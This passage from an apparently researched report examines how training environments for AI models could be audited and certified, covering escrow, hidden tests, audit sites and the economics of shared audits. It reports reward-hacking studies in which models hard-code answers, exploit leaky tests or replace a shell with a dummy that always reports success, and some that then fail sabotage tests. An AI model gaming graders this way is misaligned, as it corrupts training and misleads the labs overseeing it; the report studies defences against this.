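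Escrow agreements commonly allow the deposit to be released if the developer goes bankrupt, abandons the product, commits a serious breach of contract, changes ownership, or dismisses much of the staff who maintain the software. The customer notifies the agent that one of these has happened, and the agent usually has five business days to tell the developer. The developer then usually has 30 days to object. If it doesn't object, the customer gets the deposit about five weeks after asking. Otherwise, the agent keeps the deposit until the parties agree or an arbitrator or court decides.

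The customer can also pay for verification, a check that the deposit is usable. Without it, the agent may check very little. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* explains that its standard inspection was visual. If the paperwork listed three CDs labelled A, B and C, staff counted the CDs and read the labels. The company sold four levels of verification beyond this inspection. The last column of the table shows what each level might establish for a training environment.

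| Level | What the agent checks | Equivalent for a training environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory and analysis | The deposit contains build instructions and the materials needed to recreate the developer's set-up. | Tasks, graders, reference solutions and software packages are all present. |
| 2. Compile test | The agent can recreate the development environment from the deposit. | The containers build from the deposited files. |
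| 3. Binary comparison | The rebuilt program matches the one the customer is running. | The lab received the version in the deposit. |
| 4. Full usability test | The rebuilt program works properly. | The tasks run and their reference solutions pass. |

Iron Mountain reported that over 76% of the deposits sent in for analysis were incomplete. It also found that 92% of the deposits it examined needed further input from the developer before they would compile, and that 38% of verified deposits had no configuration or build instructions.

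These figures come from a company that used them to advertise its verification service. The company does not give sample sizes or dates, and customers who pay for an analysis may have more reason than most to doubt their deposits. An incomplete deposit may also be missing only a file that the developer could send the same day. But some customers want these checks too. *Guidance on Source Code Escrow* (2025), from Virginia's state technology agency, VITA, includes contract wording that requires the agent to check the files, take an inventory and run a compile test.

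Codekeeper, another escrow provider, lists ordinary faults in deposits, such as missing components, instructions that assume unwritten knowledge, and build scripts that refer to the developer's internal servers. A training environment can easily have the same faults and still run correctly on the vendor's machines. A certifier should therefore build the environment from the deposited files instead of accepting a copy that the vendor has already set up.

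### What escrow could do for an environment

An escrow agent would be most useful for preserving the version that the certifier examined. A fingerprint shows whether two copies match, but it can't recover a lost or altered copy. With the original in escrow, a re-checker could repeat a disputed audit, and a certifier could attack the same files when a stronger model appears. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) describes automatic daily copying from the developer's code repository. The agent would have to keep every version of a certified environment, because a daily copy that overwrote the last one would soon replace the files that the certificate covers.

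The deposit would also need to include the software packages and web pages that the tasks depend on. Otherwise a task could stop working even though its own files had not changed, as happened with twelve tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Escrow could also keep some tests hidden, so that the vendor could not tune its grader to them and the model could not read them. In the date-library task, a model could hard-code the right answer for 29 February 2000. The certifier might write tests which check that the library also accepts 29 February 2400 and rejects 29 February 1900. It would confirm that the reference solution passes these tests, then deposit them with the agent. During training, the lab would send the agent a sample of rewarded attempts, and the agent would run the hidden tests and report how many attempts failed.

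The agent should report only the total number of failures. Separate verdicts on 1,000 attempts could reveal up to 1,000 bits of information about the hidden tests. The total has only 1,001 possible values, so it reveals at most log₂(1,001), or about 10 bits. If a lab used the separate verdicts as rewards, the hidden tests would become part of the grader, and the model could then learn to cheat them as well.

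A lab might still refuse to send out its model's attempts, since they show what the model can do. The hidden tests could run on the lab's own machines instead, but then the lab's staff could probably read the tests, and the model might too.

Escrow is usually meant to release the source code if the supplier fails, but this matters less here. A lab often receives the environment as a container that it runs itself, so it could keep training if the vendor went bankrupt, though the vendor's repairs would stop. The lab could continue them more easily if the deposit included the build scripts, the reference solutions and the vendor's collection of known exploits. The usual release conditions suit vendors with fewer than 20 employees, where a few departures could end all maintenance. A change-of-ownership condition would also protect a lab if a rival bought its vendor.

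Labs would need to change the standard terms, though. According to Escode, escrow agreements only let the customer support the released software internally, so a lab should make sure the agreement also lets it train on the repaired environment. Five weeks is also too long to wait during a training run, and Baldia advises customers with critical software to negotiate shorter deadlines.

In *Source Code Escrow*, Mezrich argues that escrow may be unnecessary, partly because escrow agents rarely release anything. The argument is even stronger for environments that a lab uses for only a few months. But preserving the certified version and keeping tests hidden are useful even if the agent never releases anything.

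Escode charges £750 to £1,250 to set up an agreement, £1,400 to £1,850 for a year's storage, and from £1,500 to more than £15,000 for verification. The first year with verification would therefore cost between £3,650 and about £18,000, or more for a complex deposit. That is far too much for a single $500 task but modest for thousands of tasks sold under a seven-figure contract. The customer typically pays for storage and verification, so vendors have less power over an escrow agent than over a certifier whose fees they pay.

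None of these services can show that a grader is sound. A grader that gave full marks to every attempt would compile, match the delivered version and accept the reference solution, so it could pass all four levels of verification. Codekeeper issues a "Recoverability Certificate" when its AI agents rebuild a deposit. If a vendor advertised such a certificate, a buyer could mistake it for evidence that the tasks resist cheating.

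### Public methods and private tasks

The certifier has to keep the tasks secret and still give labs enough information to judge its work. AI benchmarks pose a similar problem. Public test questions end up in training data, but outsiders cannot judge an entirely private benchmark, and its owner may favour paying clients. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including its questions, answers and scoring rules, while publishing what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

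One example is a face-recognition test run by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST tested every vendor's algorithm on the same images, kept the images secret even after the test, and published detailed results. The secrecy prevented vendors from tuning their algorithms to the images, and the published results let buyers compare the products.

The same division would suit a certifier of environments, with one change. Truong and colleagues would hide the scoring thresholds, but a certifier would need to publish its pass mark and its definition of an exploit so that labs could interpret a certificate. It would keep the tasks, graders and current attack scripts private.

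Secrecy is also harder to arrange for environments than it was for NIST, which owned the secret images. An environment's secret tasks belong to the vendor or the lab, which has to trust the certifier with them.

Economic theory gives some support for combining a public method with randomness. Truong and colleagues cite a model by Ederer and colleagues (2018) in which a principal announces two possible sets of weights for judging an agent's work and picks one at random. The agent spreads its effort over everything that might count. This can work better than any fully transparent rule if the agent dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the principal does. A certifier could likewise announce two possible attacking models and choose one at random, so vendors would have to prepare for both.

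### Where to run the audit

The certifier could work on the vendor's premises, inside a lab or at a neutral site with no outside connection. Each arrangement is weak on at least one of leakage, attacker strength and independence.

| | At the vendor | Inside the lab | Neutral sealed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Low, unless the attacker is a rented model | Low for tasks the lab has bought; the auditor also sees the lab's secrets | Low, if the operator erases everything afterwards |
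| Strongest attacker | A public model | The lab's unreleased model | An open-weight model |
| Independence | Low, because the vendor controls the machines | Limited, because the lab controls access and some of what the auditor may publish | High, if no single vendor or lab funds the site |

Escrow agents hold the deposited files, but they also work on the developer's premises. In Escode's *Standard Build Verification*, consultants watch the developer rebuild the program on its own machines and document every step. A certifier could likewise attack an environment on the vendor's machines without taking a copy away, which should reassure the vendor. But the vendor could configure those machines to make an attack fail, for example with tighter permissions than a lab would use, and a fingerprint of the files would not reveal this.

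An auditor inside the lab can use the strongest attacker and read the exploit reports from training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model miss problems that arise earlier in development. Such outsiders would also miss exploits that a model discovers halfway through training.

Labs have begun to admit such auditors to assess the safety of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require the removal of some sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements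 with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they gave less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

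Auditors who rely on a lab for access can come under pressure even if the lab pays them nothing. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it accepts free use of the models. Any of the four companies in its pilot could withdraw without the public learning of it. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected the pilot's design and some of its judgments. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A certifier in that position might hesitate to report how readily a lab's model cheated, although it would have less reason to be lenient with the vendor.

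Working inside a lab is also a problem before a sale, because the lab would have to receive the tasks to attack them and could then train on them without buying them. A vendor would want a contract forbidding this, but would struggle to detect a breach.

The certifier would build the environment from the escrow deposit at a neutral site and attack it there. Escode offers the build step, in which a consultant rebuilds the program in a new computing environment and records every fix it needed. Codekeeper erases its test environments after testing. Labs are unlikely to move an unreleased model's parameters to such a site, so the attacker would have to be an open-weight model.

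A lab and a certifier could combine the two approaches. The certifier would first audit the environment at the sealed site and publish the result, so every lab would have the same independent baseline. A lab that decided to buy the environment could then run the certifier's attack scripts with its own unreleased model, while an outside evaluator already working at the lab watched. Only the number of tasks attacked, the number broken and a description of each exploit would leave the lab.

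For tasks sold to several labs, it may be better to rent the attacking model at the first stage. More companies already have those tasks, so a leak does less harm and a stronger attacker is more useful. The vendor would still lose a sale if the model's developer kept the tasks, so the vendor should have a say in which model the certifier rents.

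## What labs would save by sharing one audit

An audit is worth buying only if it costs the lab less than a bad grader would. People disagree about how much bad graders cost. Labs that buy the same tasks may also save money by splitting the cost of one audit, provided they trust it enough not to repeat it.

### Training with a bad grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with a weak grader and with a strong one. Each grader was a model that checked answers against a rubric. On medical answers written before training, the weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% of the criteria and the strong one 4.8%, judged against a panel of three leading models.

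During training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. An audit of a grader on an untrained model's answers can therefore badly understate how often the grader will be wrong later.

Under the weak grader, the model's score on HealthBench, an outside test of medical conversations, peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward did not reflect this decline, so a lab relying on it would have paid for 250 more steps that made the model worse. Under the strong grader, the HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain some of the difference, although two larger models exploited the weak grader in the same way.

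Even with the strong grader, judges that ignored the rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers on 78.4% of prompts. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and training produced longer answers with more false claims. An audit that only checked that the grader applied its rubric correctly would miss this fault.

For coding, the best evidence is more reassuring. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found that leaky tests changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points, the result Gupta and Joshi cite. Zhang fixed the main comparisons before collecting the data, then trained the same model in five runs on 250 programming tasks with their original tests, about three per task, and in five more runs with a different set of about 105 tests per task.

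At 95% confidence, the original tests reduced accuracy by at most 0.75 points. But training improved accuracy by only about two points, so the tests could still have removed roughly a third of the benefit. The models in the study had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, while leading labs' models are far larger and train for far longer.

The leaky tests probably did little harm because the model learned nothing new from them. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and the share of rewards going to wrong programs did not grow during training. A reusable exploit, or a larger model that keeps searching for one, could do more damage.

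Zhang also found that a check that takes little compute can predict, before training, which tasks will most often reward wrong solutions. The untrained model wrote 16 solutions per task, and the check flagged any task where a solution passed the original tests but failed the larger set. During training, 45.9% of rewarded attempts on flagged tasks failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the others. A lab could repair or drop the flagged tasks first. But the check needs a second, stronger set of tests, which a purchased task may not have.

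### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

The harm would be much greater if a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in 2025, after training models in the company's production coding environments. The models that learned to hack their rewards also failed unrelated tests, including tests for sabotage and for cooperation with malicious people.

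Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute then tried to reproduce the result with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe training four models on programming problems with three known exploits. Some models were given a prompt that described the exploits and included an instruction not to use them. Others were first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the exploits.

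Most of the models learned to cheat, but few misbehaved consistently. In one run, a model failed a test called Frame Colleague 65% of the time but failed three other tests at most 5.5% of the time. The documents made two of the models misbehave more even before any reinforcement learning, so cheating was not the only cause of the misbehavior.

A later study, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that models that learned to cheat did not develop other kinds of misbehaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov gave two open models a wide range of exploitable coding environments and let them discover the exploits for themselves. One model replaced the command shell with a dummy program that always reported success. Both models tried to cheat more often in unfamiliar environments, but scored close to zero on the six misbehaviour tests from Anthropic's study.

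Imitation training could still make both models misbehave broadly. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the earlier studies' results may have differed because their models learned about the exploits from documents. They also concede that their own training may have been too weak or too short. In all three projects, models learned to cheat in exploitable environments, but it is unclear when this leads to worse behaviour. A lab deciding what to pay for audits should treat the spread of cheating to new coding tasks as a likely harm, and wider misbehaviour as a less certain but potentially much larger one.

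### What an audit costs

Automated checks are cheap. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports that execution checks on 49 SWE-bench tasks cost $14.36 in model fees, or about 29 cents per task. Checking 873 patches from the SWE-smith training data cost $45.88, or about 5 cents each, and a similar check of a second training set cost $26.75.

Human review costs far more. *Every Benchmark is Broken*, by jonathanpgabor, reports that reviewers spent an average of three hours on each Terminal-Bench 2 task. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $300 per task. Even so, 28 of the 89 tasks later needed repair. In jonathanpgabor's own quick audit, a model rated the tests of 15 tasks as doubtful. After reading those tasks, jonathanpgabor found real weaknesses in ten, judged two to be sound, and lacked the expertise to check the other three.

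Dan and colleagues report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging problems that two automated audits had flagged on 200 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, or about two hours per task. For 45 of those tasks, the engineers concluded that the flagged problem was not real. Overall, the project repaired or discarded 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

At $100 an hour, the engineers' time would cost $40,400, or $55 for each of the 731 tasks. The project discarded 89 tasks. A lab that had bought them at $1,000 each would have lost $89,000, more than twice the cost of the engineers' time. An audit before purchase could therefore save a lab money even if nobody repaired any tasks.

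Training on a task can cost more than buying it. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates the training cost at $2,400 per task. It assumes five training runs, each with 64 attempts at the task. At an assumed 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, each run costs $480.

The $2,400 estimate was a forecast for a year ahead, based on the retail price of one model. The same calculation gives $480 for all five runs at 100,000 tokens per attempt, which Erdil and colleagues considered typical at the time. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments and was arguing that labs should pay more for them. Still, a $300 audit costs an eighth of $2,400, and model fees of 29 cents are negligible.

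### When sharing pays

Suppose *N* labs buy the same task. If each audits it separately at a cost of *A*, they spend *N* × *A*. If they share a certifier's audit that costs *C*, and each lab still does a smaller check costing *R*, they spend *C* + *N* × *R*.

Suppose a lab's own audit (*A*) costs $300, the certifier's audit (*C*) costs $450, and the checks each lab still runs on a certified task (*R*) cost $60. The certifier's audit costs more because the certifier also has to document its evidence, handle disputes and cover its overheads. For $60, a lab could confirm the fingerprint, attack the task with its own model and have someone read a few results.

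| Labs buying the task | Separate audits | One shared audit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | $510 | −$210 |
| 2 | $600 | $570 | $30 |
| 3 | $900 | $630 | $270 |
| 5 | $1,500 | $750 | $750 |

Sharing one audit breaks even at *N* = *C*/(*A* − *R*) labs, which is just under two here. Sharing among five labs halves the cost. But most vendors have at most three customers, so a saving of 30% or less is more realistic for most tasks.

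The saving also depends on how much labs trust the certificate. If each lab spent $150 on its remaining check instead of $60, it would take three labs to break even, and five labs would save only 20%. A lab that repeated the whole audit would save nothing.

Under an exclusive sale, *N* is 1, so an independent audit costs $210 more than the lab's own. Since exclusive tasks are already expensive, a lab might accept the extra cost to get an independent opinion before buying. If most vendors sell exclusively, as Kourabi and Patel report, sharing would save money only on tasks from a minority of vendors. A certifier could still reuse its attack tools and trained staff across exclusive tasks, which would lower *C*.

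Cheaper audits would reduce the dollar savings from sharing. If automation cut all three costs to a tenth, each of five labs would save $15 per task instead of $150. For 10,000 tasks, each lab would still save $150,000, but some labs might prefer to spend that much to keep their tasks private.

### The cost of trusting a delegate

Banks do a similar job for savers. *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984) explains why many small lenders might pay one intermediary to monitor a borrower for all of them. *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) gives a simpler version of the argument, with numbers.

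A firm needs $1 million, which 10,000 savers could provide at $100 each. Its project will be worth $1.4 million with a probability of 80% and $1 million otherwise, but only the owner will see the result. Savers who can't check have to threaten to close the firm if it pays less than it promised. The firm will genuinely be short of money 20% of the time, so carrying out the threat destroys $200,000 of value on average.

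Monitoring the firm costs $200 and avoids this loss. If every saver did it, they would spend $2 million in total. A single delegate could do it for $200, but the savers could not see whether it had done the work. Delegation pays if

*K* + *D* ≤ min(*S*, *m* × *K*),

where *K* is the cost of monitoring once, *D* is the cost of making the delegate trustworthy, *S* is the loss that monitoring avoids, and *m* is the number of lenders. In the example, *D* could be as high as $199,800.

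For a training task, *K* is the $300 cost of an audit and *m* is the number of labs. *D* is the added cost of sharing, which is the certifier's extra $150 plus $60 for each lab's check, or $450 for five labs. Comparing *K* + *D* with *m* × *K* gives the same break-even point as before.

*S* shows whether anyone should pay for the audit. Suppose 10% of tasks are defective, an audit finds 60% of the defects, and each defect found saves a lab $3,400 (a $1,000 price plus $2,400 of computing). The audit is then worth $204 per task to each lab. No lab would pay $300 per task for its own audit, but five labs could share one for $150 each. Sharing can therefore lead to audits that would not otherwise happen, as well as replace duplicates.

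If each defect wasted only a tenth as much, which is compatible with Zhang's result, the audit would be worth about $20 to each lab, so only an automated audit would be worth buying. These sums exclude the cost of a model learning to cheat on other tasks.

In Diamond's model, a bank becomes trustworthy by promising its depositors a fixed payment and lending to many firms. Bad luck on individual loans averages out, so a bank that monitors its borrowers can nearly always pay. A certifier could similarly promise compensation for any defects it misses and spread that risk across many environments.

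A certifier's risks average out across environments only if they are unrelated. If a new model learned to beat a common type of grader, hundreds of certified environments could fail in the same month, and the claims could bankrupt even an honest certifier. A certifier also has less at stake than a bank, which loses its own money when a loan goes bad.

Labs might also neglect their remaining checks. Carletti, Cerasi and Daltung (2004), in *Multiple-bank lending*, weigh the benefits of several banks lending to the same firm against the temptation for each to leave the monitoring to the others. A lab that knew four others were testing the same task would also be tempted to rely on them. The certifier could reduce this temptation by giving full results only to labs that reported what their own checks had found.

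### When one audit misses a defect

If each audit independently finds 60% of defects, three separate audits together find about 94% (1 − 0.4³). A single shared audit finds 60%, and the remaining 40% reach every buyer.

This comparison overstates the benefit of separate audits, because each lab learns only what its own audit found. Unless the labs report their findings and the vendor repairs the tasks for everyone, each lab still trains with 40% of the defects, as it would after a shared audit. However, a given defect gets past all three separate audits only 6.4% of the time, compared with 40% for a shared audit. Separate audits therefore make it more likely that at least one lab will notice a problem and warn the others, if it is willing to.

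The labs' remaining checks would recover part of the loss. If each check found a fifth of the defects the certifier had missed, a lab would train with 32% of the defects, fewer than if it had done a full audit itself. With enough buyers, the savings could also pay for a second certifier. Two certifiers and five small checks would cost $1,200, compared with $1,500 for five separate audits. If the two certifiers missed defects independently, together they would find 84% of them.

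Separate audits may not be very independent, since labs would probably use the same few AI models to do them. Buchanan and colleagues had two coding agents from different companies audit the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The agents' verdicts had a κ of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure does not show how often both agents missed the same defect, because it also counts the cases where both were right.

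Audits that use different methods seem to overlap much less in what they find. In the SWE-Bench Pro project, one audit compared instructions with tests and flagged 161 of the 731 tasks. Another examined failed attempts and flagged 54, of which 15 were among the 161. About 12 would overlap by chance. Some of these flags were false alarms, but the small overlap suggests each method found problems the other was poorly suited to find.

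The Terminal-Bench repairs also drew on several sources. Of the 28 repaired tasks, Z.ai's earlier audit had flagged 11, public reports led to 5, and Buchanan and colleagues' audit identified 14, with some overlap. Rajan later found four wrong solutions, on two tasks, that the benchmark's tests accepted and the repairs had not addressed. Labs that pay for a second audit should therefore choose one that uses a different method, since a second company using the same model and prompt may add little.

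### Alternatives to a certificate

Large labs can audit tasks themselves. They can attack the tasks with their unreleased models, learn from exploits found in training and keep everything confidential, but they have to find the staff. CMLKevin and Sun report, from conversations with employees, that Chinese labs typically assign too few people to this work because project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities. Smaller labs would probably gain more than large ones from sharing an audit.

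Free audit tools reduce the cost for everyone. *rlenv_audit* is open source and can attempt simple repairs on a local copy. Failing any one check fails the whole audit, which avoids the main weakness of Rajan's weighted score. But its small reward test searches for exploits much less thoroughly than a deliberate attack on every task would. A vendor can also run it repeatedly until an environment passes. If every lab relied on the same tool, they would all miss the same defects, as they would with a single certifier, but nobody would be responsible for the result.

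Labs could also share lists of exploits. Terminal Wrench, a public collection that Rajan cites, contains 331 exploitable environments and 3,632 recorded exploits. If three labs pooled everything they found, each would have the results of all three audits, which is the 94% in the earlier example. The vendor is the natural choice to collect the reports because it can fix the task for all its customers and doesn't compete with them.

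Shared lists help less against unreported exploits, as the hardening experiments of Zeng and colleagues showed. Publishing the lists is also risky, because two models in the UK experiments learned to cheat after training on documents about the exploits, without any hints in the prompt. Labs should probably exchange exploit details privately and keep them out of training data.

jonathanpgabor suggests maintaining benchmarks like open-source software, with frequent numbered updates and repairs from anyone. A benchmark maintainer objected that constant changes make it hard to compare results over time. That matters less for training environments, where a lab mainly needs the current version to work.

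A vendor could instead offer a warranty that refunds the price of any task in which the lab finds an exploit. This would give the vendor a direct reason to look for exploits, and only disputed tasks would need an independent audit. If labs disputed 5% of tasks and each dispute required a $450 audit, audits would average $22.50 per task sold, far less than certifying every task.

A warranty pays only after the lab finds the defect, though, and a $1,000 refund would not cover $2,400 of wasted computing. A small vendor might also be unable to pay if one exploit worked on its whole catalogue. The contract would have to define an exploit and specify which attacker's exploits count. A certificate has to settle the same terms, so the two could work well together. The lab and vendor would use the certifier's published standard to settle disputes, and the refund would give the vendor a reason to keep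 improving tasks that had already passed.

### Outside audits so far

CMLKevin and Sun propose placing auditors inside Chinese labs. Their proposal is unusual because it concerns environments that vendors sell, not public benchmarks or free collections. The two organise an AI safety community in China whose courses attract lab employees, and they say they are on good terms with several labs. They estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction.

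One reason given for the plan is that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi released reportedly had leaks in their version histories. *Avalon-M1* reports a far lower figure, but it counted only one kind of leak.

If the same group worked in several labs that bought from the same vendors, it could find an exploit in one lab and check for it in the others. This would save duplicate work without a formal certificate, but only if each lab let the group use what it had learned elsewhere. The group's planned public reports would give outsiders some of the same benefit. In mid-November the group was still looking for partners and funding, and it had no results to report.

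The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026, promotes audits of whole AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million. The institute works on policies and auditing standards and does not plan to carry out audits itself.

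In a framework paper, Brundage (2026) and many co-authors propose that auditors examine a company's information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They describe four levels of assurance. According to Kahn, the lowest resembles the limited outside testing that labs already commission, and the highest would be strong enough to support international agreements.

Company audits are easier to share, because one report can serve all of a company's customers, insurers and investors. Such an audit could check whether the lab tests its environments before training on them, though it would not show whether a particular grader is sound. An insurer that required company audits could therefore also create demand for certified environments.

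Both kinds of audit need people with scarce skills. Kahn notes that few people have both the technical and governance knowledge to audit AI companies, and that those companies often hire the people who do. An environment certifier would need less governance knowledge, but it would compete with labs and vendors for engineers who are good at breaking graders. Paying those engineers could push the certifier's costs well above the $450 in the example.
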